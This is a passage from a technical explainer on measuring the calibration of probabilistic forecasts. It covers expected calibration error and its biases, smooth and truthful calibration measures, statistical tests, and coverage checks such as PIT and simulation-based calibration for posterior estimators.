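| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

ECE = (11 × 0.08 + 7 × 0.08 + 3 × 0.24 + 7 × 0.48 + 2 × 0.05) / 30 = 0.19

The largest gap, 0.48, is the maximum calibration error. It can depend entirely on one tiny bin, even a bin with a single case.

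ECE is in the same units as the forecasts, so it is easier to interpret than the squared calibration loss. In the long run, A and B have an ECE of 0, and C and D have an ECE of 0.15. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish C's overconfidence from D's hedging.

Some evaluators replace the bins with a smooth curve of outcomes against forecasts. The Integrated Calibration Index, which Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024) describe in *Probabilistic Scores of Classifiers, Calibration is not Enough*, is the average distance between this curve and the diagonal over all cases. The evaluator no longer chooses bins but still has to decide how much to smooth.

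### How much of the error is chance

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives forecasts near 0.5 to 1,000 cases, and the evaluator sorts them into ten bins of 100. The observed frequency in each bin varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the average gap between forecast and observed frequency is about 0.04. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so positive and negative ones don't cancel, and the model's expected ECE is about 0.04 even though its true calibration error is zero.

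More bins make this worse and more data make it better.

| Cases | Bins | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with forecasts near 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 |

The bias is smaller for forecasts near 0 or 1, where outcomes vary less. For forecasts of 0.9 in bins of 100, it is about 0.024. An ECE of 0.03 may therefore be strong evidence of miscalibration in one test but less than chance alone would produce in another.

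Chance also makes good and bad models look more alike. A perfectly calibrated model has a true error of 0 but an expected measured ECE of 0.04. If the model's forecasts were instead 0.05 too high in all ten bins, its expected measured ECE would be about 0.058. The expected gap between the two is therefore only about 0.018, although their true errors differ by 0.05.

Debiased estimates subtract the part that chance would produce. This is simplest for squared gaps, because the expected squared gap in a bin is the true squared gap plus the variance of the observed frequency. An evaluator can estimate that variance from the bin itself and compute

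(y_b − q_b)² − y_b(1 − y_b) / (n_b − 1)

for each bin before averaging. In the example, chance contributes about 0.0025 to each squared gap, and the correction subtracts about the same amount. The result averages to roughly zero for the calibrated model, though it may be slightly negative in a particular test. The correction removes the noise within each bin, but it can't recover errors that cancel when the evaluator averages different forecasts together.

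A separate interval for each bin shows which bins have too few cases. *Reliably Calibrated Isotonic Regression* (Nyberg and Klami, 2021) starts from a uniform prior over the bin's true frequency and updates it with Bayes' rule. If the event happened in k of n cases, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The 95% interval is 0.09 to 0.91 for a bin with one event in two cases, and about 0.40 to 0.60 for a bin with 50 events in 100 cases.

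Small bins can appear even in large datasets. Nyberg and Klami studied purchase predictions for 200,000 visitors to an online shop, 4.8% of whom bought something. They used isotonic regression, a recalibration method that sets the bins from the data. The widest interval spanned more than 0.8. Bins with wide intervals tend to contain the most likely buyers, who matter most to the shop. Merging bins until no interval was wider than 0.1 to 0.3 barely reduced discrimination.

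### Bin choice and sudden jumps

Wide bins reduce noise but can hide real errors. If an evaluator puts all of C's forecasts in one bin, the average forecast is 0.5, the rain frequency is 0.5, and the ECE is zero. With two bins, the ECE is 0.15. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

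Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show the same problem in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*. They evaluated versions of one image classifier trained on different subsets of CIFAR-100, a standard image dataset with 100 classes. The relationship between measured calibration error and prediction quality reversed when the number of bins changed from 5 to 2,000.

Computing ECE separately for every distinct forecast would avoid the choice of bins, but tiny changes in the forecasts could then change ECE a lot. Suppose A's forecast changes from 0.5 to 0.501 on wet-looking days and 0.499 on dry-looking days, a difference no user would notice. Each kind of day now has its own forecast, with observed frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2. A's grouping loss has therefore become calibration loss, and its long-run ECE jumps from 0 to 0.299.

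In the extreme case that Błasiok and colleagues describe, the outcome is fully predictable from the input, and the same kind of change raises ECE from 0 to almost 0.5. With equal-width bins, the measured error depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. An even number puts a boundary at 0.5 that separates the two forecasts, giving an error near 0.5, while an odd number puts both forecasts in the same bin, giving an error of 0.

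Such jumps may be rare in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) proves that when there are finitely many possible inputs, ECE can jump only at models that give the same forecast to different inputs. The paper also introduces a version of ECE that changes smoothly because it adds random noise to the model's raw outputs. On the image benchmarks CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this version gave nearly the same results as ordinary binned ECE. This is good evidence that published results for image classifiers are not artefacts of the jumps. It is less reassuring for models that state round numbers such as 70% or 80%, because they give the same forecast to many different cases.

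### Distance from calibration and smooth measures

Błasiok and colleagues start from what a calibration measure should measure. They define a model's distance from calibration as the smallest average change to its forecasts that would make it perfectly calibrated:

distance(q) = the minimum of E|q(x) − g(x)| over all calibrated models g

If A states 0.501 and 0.499, changing both back to 0.5 restores calibration, so the distance is only 0.001.

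This distance has a practical drawback. As *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) notes, forecasts and outcomes alone do not determine it, because it also depends on the inputs. For example, if the morning's readings show only which kind of day it is, the calibrated models are A and B. D differs from each by 0.15, so its distance is 0.15.

Suppose the readings also include a meaningless detail, such as the last digit of the barometer, that a forecaster can use to pick out a quarter of the days of each kind. The forecaster could then swap D's two forecasts on those days. The days with a forecast of 0.65 would be three-quarters wet-looking and one-quarter dry-looking, so it would rain on 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of them. Likewise, it would rain on 35% of the days with a forecast of 0.35. This forecaster is calibrated and differs from D by only 0.3 on a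 quarter of days, or 0.075 on average. D's record is the same with or without the extra detail, but its distance from calibration is at most half as large with it.

An evaluator with only forecasts and outcomes can still estimate a lower bound, which Błasiok and colleagues call the lower distance to calibration. The smooth calibration error comes within a factor of two of it:

smCE = the maximum of E[w(q) × (Y − q)] over all smooth weights w

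As before, Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. The weight w(q) must lie between −1 and 1 and may change no faster than q does. To find errors, the evaluator gives positive weight to forecasts that are too low and negative weight to those that are too high. The maximum would be the ECE if there were no limit on how fast w(q) could change. The limit forces nearly equal forecasts to have nearly equal weights, so a tiny change in the forecasts can't produce a large change in the result.

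In the table, the distances assume that the readings show only the kind of day.

| Forecaster | States (truth 0.8 / 0.2) | ECE | Distance from calibration | Smooth calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, slightly changed | 0.501 / 0.499 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| B | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0675 |
| D | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |

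C and D have the same ECE, but C's smooth error is three times as large. D's two forecasts are closer together, so their weights can differ less. Smooth error is therefore not in the same units as ECE, and a model can have a smooth error of 0.02 when every forecast is off by 0.15.

*$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) shows that the smooth calibration error is small when no simple, smooth adjustment of the forecasts would reduce the squared loss by much.

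Several related measures are easier to compute or to draw. Kernel calibration error compares every pair of cases:

kCE² = (1/N²) Σ (y_i − q_i)(y_j − q_j) K(q_i, q_j)

The sum runs over all pairs i and j, and the kernel K is larger when the two forecasts are more similar. A model that makes many similar forecasts that are too low produces many positive terms, while chance errors mostly cancel. Błasiok and colleagues prove that the Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with the gap between the forecasts, gives a measure that tracks the distance from calibration. With the popular Gaussian kernel, the measure does not track this distance and can miss models that are far from calibrated.

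SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, is designed to look more like ordinary ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that SmoothECE averages the errors y − q over neighbouring forecasts and sets the width of the neighbourhood equal to the resulting calibration error. A search finds this width, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose it.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, instead fixed the width at 0.05 to make the results comparable with earlier binned ones. This weakens the mathematical guarantee. At that width, SmoothECE can be up to 21 times the lower distance to calibration, or up to 0.05 below it.

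Evaluators who prefer bins can add the bin width to the binned ECE, a correction from Błasiok and colleagues. In the long run, the sum is at least as large as the distance from calibration. Ten equal-width bins add 0.1, which is a lot, but without the correction a low binned ECE doesn't guarantee that a model is close to calibrated.

### Small errors that matter for decisions

A small smooth calibration error does not guarantee that forecasts are safe to act on. Suppose A makes the tiny change the wrong way round, stating 0.499 on wet-looking days and 0.501 on dry-looking ones. The smooth error is again 0.0003, but someone who moves a party indoors when the chance of rain is at least 0.5 now does so on the dry-looking days instead of the wet-looking ones. With the earlier penalties of 0.5 for each kind of mistake, their average loss is 0.40, compared with 0.25 if they followed the original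 A.

ECE does reveal this problem, with a value of 0.301. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that ECE puts an upper limit on how much users could gain by relabelling the forecasts before acting, but the smooth error doesn't. In their even more extreme example, a model with almost no smooth error has the worst possible loss, and relabelling its forecasts reduces that loss to zero.

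The jumps in ECE also matter in practice, because a tiny change in a forecast can change a decision if the forecast is close to the threshold for acting.

Gopalan and colleagues build on an earlier remedy of adding random noise to the forecasts before using them. If the party's organizer adds a random number between −0.1 and 0.1 to each of the reversed forecasts, the choice becomes almost a coin toss, and the average loss falls from 0.40 to about 0.25. The noise keeps the organizer from consistently choosing wrong, but it adds no information about the weather. For a smoothly calibrated model, the right amount of noise depends on the smooth error, which an evaluator can estimate.

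### Measures that don't reward misreporting

Unlike proper scores, most calibration measures give forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs. Of the four forecasters, A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but over 1,000 days their expected ECEs are 0.013 and 0.014. B's is slightly higher because B divides the days into two groups, and smaller groups have noisier frequencies. B could lower its expected ECE by ignoring what it knows and stating 0.5 every day.

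The difference grows as the forecasts become more varied. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider cases whose true probabilities are spread between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who states these probabilities exactly almost never repeats a forecast, so the ECE is at least 1/3 when only identical forecasts are grouped together. A forecaster who always states 0.5 has an ECE close to zero on a large sample. Hartline and colleagues prove that for ECE, smooth calibration error and the other measures known at the time, replacing all the forecasts in a sample with their average never increases the measured error.

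Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a truthful calibration measure in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*. A measure is truthful if forecasters who know the true probabilities minimize their expected error by stating them. Hartline and colleagues built the first perfectly truthful one for a fixed set of independent cases. Their averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) works as follows:

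1. Pick a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, and split the cases into those with forecasts below t and those with forecasts of at least t.
2. Add up the errors q − Y in each group and square each total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by N².
4. Average the result over all thresholds.

The expected value of ATB is the sum of two terms. The first is the forecasts' error computed with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, which is zero for an honest forecaster. The second, (1/N²) Σ p(1 − p), is noise that doesn't depend on the forecasts.

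The usual squared version of binned ECE differs only in dividing each bin's squared total by the number of cases in the bin. This makes the noise grow with the number of bins in use, so a forecaster can reduce it by giving coarser forecasts. ATB removes that incentive. The slowest part of computing ATB is sorting the forecasts.

Lu and colleagues extended the method to forecasts with many classes. Their truthful measure for individual classes ranked the image classifiers much more consistently as the number of bins changed, which suggests that ECE is unstable partly because it gives better scores to coarse forecasts.

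Perfect truthfulness is impossible when forecasts come one after another. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, show how a forecaster can repair a bad record. Suppose each of the first 100 days has a 50% chance of rain, the next 100 are certain to be dry, and the last 100 are certain to be wet. An honest forecaster states 0.5, then 0, then 1. If it rains on 55 of the first 100 days, the honest forecaster's ECE is (100/300) × 0.05 = 0.017. A dishonest forecaster keeps saying 0.5 for ten of the dry days. It has then rained on 55 of the 110 days with that forecast, so the ECE is zero.

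Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can remove every incentive for forecasters to lie and still reliably separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. They also construct measures for which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially as the number of forecasts grows. The impossibility therefore matters little in practice for a long test, provided the evaluator uses one of these measures rather than ECE, which does not limit the gain from lying in this way.

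### Testing against chance

The most flexible test simulates what would happen if the model were calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues describe a version by Vaicenavicius and colleagues:

1. Compute a calibration measure, such as ECE, from the actual outcomes.
2. Keep the forecasts and draw new outcomes from them, so that a case with a forecast of 0.7 has the event in 70% of draws.
3. Compute the measure for the simulated outcomes, and repeat many times.
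4. Find the share of simulations with a larger error than the actual one. This is the p-value.

A small p-value means that a calibrated model would rarely have an ECE this high. The test accounts for ECE's bias because the simulated values contain the same bias. In the example with 1,000 cases and ten bins, about 5% of simulated values exceed 0.056, so an observed ECE of 0.04 is unremarkable and one of 0.07 is strong evidence of miscalibration. Silva Filho and colleagues applied the test to their three-class example of 30 cases. The ECE averaged 0.18 across the classes, and only 1.6% of 1,000 simulated values exceeded it.

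The same simulations can add bands to a reliability diagram to show how far each point could fall from the diagonal by chance. For forecasts near 0.5 and bins of 100, the 95% band runs from about 0.40 to 0.60. Each band covers only one bin, so with ten independent bins, a calibrated model has a 40% chance that at least one point falls outside its band. Bröcker and Smith's consistency resampling also redraws the forecasts, because the number of cases in each bin would differ in another test.

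Spiegelhalter's z, which the statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed in 1986, needs neither bins nor simulation. It compares the model's Brier score with the score it should expect if its own forecasts were true. For one case, the difference is

(q − Y)² − q(1 − q) = (Y − q)(1 − 2q)

Adding this up over all cases and dividing by its standard deviation gives

z = Σ (Y − q)(1 − 2q) / √( Σ (1 − 2q)² q(1 − q) )

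For a calibrated model and a reasonably large sample, z roughly follows a standard bell curve, so values beyond about ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level. Positive values mean the Brier score is worse than the forecasts imply, which usually indicates overconfidence. After 100 days in the town, C's expected z is 6.9 and D's is −3.1. After 30 days they are 3.8 and −1.7, so C's overconfidence becomes clear sooner than D's hedging.

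The factor 1 − 2q gives no weight to forecasts of 0.5 and weights of opposite sign to forecasts above and below 0.5, so some errors cancel. If a forecaster states 0.7 and 0.3 equally often and the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, every forecast is too low by 0.1, but the expected z is zero.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test compares counts in bins, usually with equal numbers of cases:

H = Σ [ (O₁ − E₁)² / E₁ + (O₀ − E₀)² / E₀ ]

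O₁ and O₀ are the numbers of cases in a bin with and without the event. E₁ and E₀ are the numbers the model predicts, found by adding up its probabilities. The evaluator compares H with a chi-squared distribution, which describes how large such a sum tends to be by chance.

The comparison is unreliable when the expected counts are small. Silva Filho and colleagues applied a three-class version to their 30 cases as an illustration and got a total of 25.3 and a p-value of 0.0003. Two-thirds of that total comes from one class in one bin, where the model predicted 0.4 cases and there were 3. They cite experiments in which the test worked satisfactorily with more than 400 cases. Van Calster and colleagues recommend against using the test at all, because the groups are artificial, the test often misses real problems, and its p-value doesn't show what kind of error there is or how large it is.

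### Calibration intercept and slope

Van Calster and colleagues recommend two numbers that do describe the error. The evaluator fits a line to the log-odds, which are ln(q / (1 − q)) for a probability q:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

The calibration slope b should be 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, which is overconfidence, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate, which is hedging. In the town, C has a slope of 0.47 and D has one of 2.24. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the evaluator fixes b at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means the model overestimates the risk on average. C and D both have an intercept of 0 because each one's errors on the two kinds of day cancel out.

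Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the calibration intercept and slope with a model of obstructive coronary artery disease. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, and other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, Austria. The intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. The intercept on its own would mean that a stated risk of 50% corresponds to a real risk of about 26%. The slope on its own would mean that a stated risk of 90% corresponds to a real risk of about 80%. The model therefore overestimated risk and was overconfident. Re-estimating its coefficients on the new patients improved its calibration.

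Estimating the slope and intercept takes less data than estimating a full calibration curve, because all the cases are used to estimate two numbers. But a straight line can't describe every error. A model may have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, and its predictions may still be too high in the middle of the risk range and too low at both ends.

Van Calster and colleagues arrange these checks in four levels. Mean calibration requires the average forecast to equal the base rate. Weak calibration requires a correct intercept and slope. Moderate calibration is calibration in the usual sense. Strong calibration, which they call utopian, requires perfect accuracy, meaning the forecast is right for every combination of inputs.

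### What a test can and can't detect

A test's power is the probability that it rejects a model that is miscalibrated. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose all the forecasts are 0.05 too high. The simulation test based on ECE with ten bins rejects this model only slightly more than half the time. A simple comparison of the average forecast with the overall frequency rejects it almost 90% of the time, because it pools all the evidence about one kind of error. But if the forecasts were 0.05 too high in half the bins and 0.05 too low in the others, the comparison would not detect these errors. An evaluator who suspects a particular error, such as overconfidence, should test for that error directly.

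So a model that passes a test on a small sample may still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggestion that a precise calibration curve needs at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without it. If 1% of patients have the event, finding 200 events requires about 20,000 patients. For small datasets, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to report only the calibration intercept and slope.

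Very large samples create the opposite problem. Suppose a model states 0.51 for events that happen half the time. With 1,000 cases, the error is about 0.6 standard deviations of chance variation, and a test will rarely detect it. With a million cases it is 20 standard deviations, and any sensible test will reject the model. The error is 0.01 in both tests, and few decisions depend on a difference that small.

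The p-value depends on both the size of the error and the size of the sample, so evaluators should also report the error with an interval around it. For the million cases, the interval would run from about 0.009 to 0.011. If evaluators set a limit on tolerable error in advance, they can check whether the whole interval lies below it. This check also prevents them from treating a small, inconclusive test as proof of calibration.

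Hartline and colleagues showed that, with N cases, a test based on ATB can distinguish a calibrated model from one whose smooth calibration error is at least a constant divided by √N. They also showed that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Halving the smallest detectable error therefore takes four times as much data.

No such guarantee is possible for ECE in general. Błasiok and colleagues explain that forecasts may take so many different values that no finite sample repeats them enough to show how often the event happens at each value. Tests can detect errors that persist across neighbouring forecasts, but errors that alternate between almost identical forecasts may look like noise.

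All of these tests also pool the whole dataset, so a model can pass them even if its predicted probabilities are too high for one subgroup and too low for another.

### More than two classes

Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish three requirements for models with more than two classes:

- Confidence calibration concerns only the top answer. Among cases where the model gives its top answer a probability of 0.8, that answer should be right 80% of the time.
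- Classwise calibration concerns each class separately. Among cases where the model gives class 3 a probability of 0.1, class 3 should occur 10% of the time.
- Multiclass calibration concerns the whole list. Among cases with the forecast (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the three classes should occur 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

Most published ECE figures for image classifiers measure calibration only for the top answer. A model can score perfectly on this measure and still mislead its users. Suppose a model always assigns three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but their true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its top answer is right 60% of the time, which matches the probability it assigned. But if the third class is a dangerous disease, users see a 10% risk when the true risk is 30%.

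Classwise calibration rules out this error, but it doesn't guarantee that the top answer is calibrated. Silva Filho and colleagues constructed 40 cases in which a model is classwise calibrated, but its top answers with a stated probability of 0.4 are right in only 7 of 20 cases, or 35%. The classwise check for class 1 pools every case in which that class received 0.4, whether or not it was the top answer, and the errors in the two groups cancel.

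Top-answer measures create an extra incentive to misreport, because the model's choice of top class determines which event the evaluator checks. Lu and colleagues show that even a measure that is truthful for yes-or-no forecasts is no longer truthful when applied to top answers. They restore truthfulness by squaring each bin's total error, as ATB does, and adding a small penalty equal to the share of wrong top answers divided by N.

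Calibration of the whole distribution is much harder to measure, because few cases have similar lists of probabilities. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) compared the average errors of several estimators. For the squared calibration error of the whole distribution with 32 classes, binning was off by 0.38 or 0.95, depending on the bins. Three kernel methods, which average over similar forecasts, were off by 0.01 to 0.06. For classwise calibration, also with 32 classes, equal-width binning was off by only about 0.02. With many classes, ordinary binning can therefore measure classwise calibration fairly well, but it is unreliable for the whole distribution.

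### Which measure to report

The choice depends on what the evaluator or user wants to know.

| Purpose | What to report |
|---|---|
| Show where forecasts go wrong | A reliability diagram with simulated bands and a histogram of the forecasts |
| Compare with published results | ECE with the same kind and number of bins, alongside the ECE expected from chance |
| Find overconfidence or hedging, especially in small samples | The calibration intercept and slope, with intervals |
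| Check whether small changes to the forecasts would make the model calibrated | Smooth calibration error, SmoothECE or Laplace kernel error |
| Choose between models or tune one | A proper score first, then a truthful calibration measure such as ATB |
| Support decisions at a known threshold | Observed frequencies near the threshold and the average loss from acting on the forecasts |
| Trust the top answer of a classifier | Confidence calibration |
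| Use the probabilities of the other classes too | Classwise calibration, and a kernel estimate for the whole distribution if users need it |

A calibration measure should always appear next to a measure of accuracy or discrimination, because a model that always predicts the base rate is well calibrated overall even though it can't distinguish one case from another. Fernandes Machado and colleagues found in simulations that choosing models by calibration metrics could give forecasts whose spread differed greatly from that of the true probabilities. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) recommends showing both properties in one diagram. In its experiments, calibration curves alone made it hard to choose between two recalibration methods. The difference became clear only when the diagram also showed how informative the forecasts remained.

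## Testing the coverage of predicted distributions

Many models predict a distribution of possible values for a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, or for several numbers at once. Each distribution is usually unique and each outcome happens once, so an evaluator can't group identical forecasts and count their outcomes. The standard tests instead record where the true value fell within each predicted distribution. These tests detect overconfidence well, but a model that has learned nothing can pass most of them.

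### The probability integral transform

Suppose that, given the morning's readings, the town's afternoon temperature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If a model forecasts a bell curve centred on 20 °C with the same spread, and the temperature turns out to be 22 °C, the model gave a probability of 0.84 to a temperature of 22 °C or less. This number is the outcome's probability integral transform (PIT):

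PIT(y; x) = the model's probability, given input x, that the outcome is at most y

If the model's distributions are right, 10% of outcomes fall below its 10% point, 20% below its 20% point and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test has three steps:

1. Take test cases that played no part in building the model.
2. Compute the PIT of each outcome. For a model that only produces random samples, use the share of samples at or below the outcome, as Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*.
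3. Draw a histogram of the values and compare it with a flat line, allowing for chance.

An overconfident model's distributions are too narrow, so too many outcomes fall in their tails and the histogram is U-shaped. A hedging model's distributions are too wide, so its histogram has a hump in the middle. If a model's forecasts are too high, outcomes tend to fall in the lower part of its distributions, and the histogram slopes down from left to right.

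### Expected coverage

A coverage test measures how often a model's prediction intervals contain the actual outcome. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval extends 1.96 of the model's stated standard deviations to each side of the mean. If the true standard deviation is σ but the model reports σ/2, the interval extends only 0.98σ to each side. It then contains about 67% of outcomes, so it misses about one in three instead of one in twenty.

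The table gives the long-run results for four models of the afternoon temperature.

| Model | PIT below 0.1 | PIT from 0.4 to 0.6 | PIT above 0.9 | Coverage of 50% interval | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 °C) | 10% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 95% |
| Too narrow (1 °C) | 26% | 10% | 26% | 26% | 67% |
| Too wide (4 °C) | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | 82% | 99.99% |
| Right spread, centre 1 °C too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | 45% | 92% |

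The bias in the last row barely affects the coverage of the 95% interval, but it makes the PIT histogram clearly lopsided. The 50% interval also separates the wide model from the correct one much better than the 95% interval does. An evaluator should therefore check coverage at many levels.

A distribution over several parameters has no single natural interval. Most researchers use the highest-density region, which is the smallest region that holds the stated probability. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) defines expected coverage as the probability that this region contains the true parameters, averaged over all the cases the model might meet. An evaluator can estimate it as follows:

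1. For each test case, draw many samples from the model's distribution.
2. Find the share of samples to which the model gives a higher density than it gives to the true value. If this share is below 0.95, the truth lies inside the 95% region.
3. For each level L, count the cases in which the share is below L. Their proportion is the coverage at that level.
4. Plot coverage against L.

A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve lies below it, and a conservative model's lies on or above it.

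Hermans and colleagues also describe a simple repair based on the curve. Someone who needs a region with 95% coverage can use whichever stated level achieves it, which is 99.99% for the model that reports half the true spread.

### Learning to infer a simulator's parameters

Overconfident distributions became an urgent problem in simulation-based inference. Scientists in many fields write simulators, programs that turn parameters into artificial data. An epidemic simulator might take an infection rate and a recovery rate and produce a map of who is infected after a month. To infer the rates from a real map, researchers need the posterior, the distribution they get by updating their prior on the data with Bayes' rule.

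The update requires the probability of the observed data under each possible setting of the parameters. For a complex simulator, this means summing over every random path the program could have taken, which is usually impossible. Simulation-based inference avoids the sum by drawing parameters from the prior, running the simulator, and training a neural network on the resulting pairs of parameters and data. In neural posterior estimation, the network outputs a distribution over the parameters, and training minimizes its average log score. In neural ratio estimation, the network learns to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones, and its output gives how much the data should raise or lower the prior probability of each parameter value.

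Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is especially harmful here because scientists use posteriors to rule out parameter values. An overly narrow posterior may exclude the true value and misdirect research, while an overly wide one only fails to exclude some false values.

Testing is also easier in this field because researchers choose the parameters of every simulation, so they know the true answer and can produce as many test cases as their computing time allows.

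### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) turned this advantage into a standard procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with it to produce data.
3. Apply the inference method to the data and draw M samples from its posterior.
4. Count the samples that are smaller than the true value. This count is the true value's rank, between 0 and M.
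5. Repeat many times and draw a histogram of the ranks, one for each parameter.

Given the data, the true value and the samples from an exact posterior come from the same distribution. The true value is therefore equally likely to have any rank among the samples, and the histogram of ranks should be flat. The rank divided by M is approximately the PIT, so the histogram can be read like a PIT histogram. A U shape means the posteriors are too narrow, a hump means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased.

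Step 1 must use many true values, because a single simulation can mislead. Suppose the prior for a parameter is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and a measurement adds noise with variance 1. If the true value is 0 and the measurement happens to be 3, the correct posterior has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71. The true value is more than two standard deviations from that mean, so the correct method appears to have failed. A program that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 gives the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.2, so it appears to have succeeded.

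Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 simulations per histogram bar and a grey band showing how much the bars would vary by chance if the method were correct. The histogram can still miss small errors. The team tested a fast approximation on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, using 1,000 simulations. Every bar stayed inside the band, but a plot of the cumulative frequencies showed slightly too many low ranks.

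The sampling algorithm can also cause a U-shaped rank histogram, even when the predictions aren't overconfident. Some algorithms produce each sample by modifying the previous one, so the samples cluster together and the true value ranks first or last too often. Keeping only samples that are many steps apart removes most of this effect.

Passing the test shows nothing about whether the simulator resembles the real world. It checks only the inference from the simulator's own data.

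### Coverage around random points

Simulation-based calibration usually examines one parameter at a time, so it can miss errors in how parameters vary together. Highest-density regions cover all the parameters at once, but the evaluator must be able to compute the model's density, which many generative models don't provide. Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), by Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, need only samples:

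1. For each simulated case, pick a random reference point in the space of parameters.
2. Measure the distance from this point to the true parameters and to each sample from the model's posterior.
3. Record the share of samples that are closer to the reference point than the truth is.
4. Check that these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many cases.

If a posterior is too narrow, its samples cluster tightly, and often nearly all or nearly none of them are closer to the reference point than the truth is. The shares of closer samples then pile up near 0 and 1. If the posterior is too wide, the shares gather around one half.

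Lemos and colleagues constructed a biased model whose highest-density regions had exactly the right coverage at every level, and TARP detected the bias. They also tried TARP on a simplified astronomy problem, in which the task was to reconstruct a 256-pixel image of a galaxy whose light had been distorted by another galaxy's gravity. With 500 simulations, an exact method passed the test and a subtly biased one failed.

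A theorem guarantees that the posterior is exact if it meets some continuity conditions and this kind of coverage is right at every level, for every way of choosing reference points from the data. No finite test can try every choice, so passing a test in practice is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests.

### How often the methods are overconfident

Hermans and colleagues ran the first large test of coverage across the field, comparing seven methods. Two of them, neural posterior estimation and neural ratio estimation, are amortized, meaning that researchers can train one network and apply it to any observation. The other five produce a posterior for a single observation. Three are sequential neural methods, which repeatedly choose new simulations near the current best guess. The other two are versions of approximate Bayesian computation, an older approach that keeps the parameter values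 whose simulated data look most like the real data.

The seven benchmarks were an artificial statistics problem, particle collisions, an epidemic, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. The number of training simulations ranged from 1,024 to 131,072. For the amortized methods, the researchers trained five networks at each training set size and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations. The other methods had to start again for every observation, so the researchers tested them on only 300 cases per benchmark and left out the two astronomy benchmarks, which required too much computation. With 300 cases, chance alone can move the measured coverage of a 95% region by about 2.5 percentage points.

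Every method was overconfident on at least one benchmark. The problem was worst with few simulations and for sequential methods, which handle one observation at a time, even though these methods are designed to need fewer simulations. Running more simulations reduced overconfidence but didn't guarantee its absence. Hermans and colleagues suggest that sequential methods can reinforce their own mistakes, because a posterior that wrongly excludes some values steers later simulations away from those values.

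Averaging the posteriors of five networks trained separately on the same simulations consistently gave higher coverage than the average single network. On the one benchmark where the researchers varied the number of networks, larger ensembles had higher coverage. Averaging probably helps because the networks' posteriors differ where the simulations don't determine the answer, so their average is wider there. Some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations didn't always help, perhaps because each one had fewer distinct examples to train on.

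Computing time affects which methods researchers can check. Evaluating an amortized method on the benchmarks that all methods could run took about 200 days of processor time, compared with 2,800 days for one of the other methods. A coverage test of an amortized method also checks the same network that researchers will use on the real data, whereas a test of the other methods checks only the general procedure.

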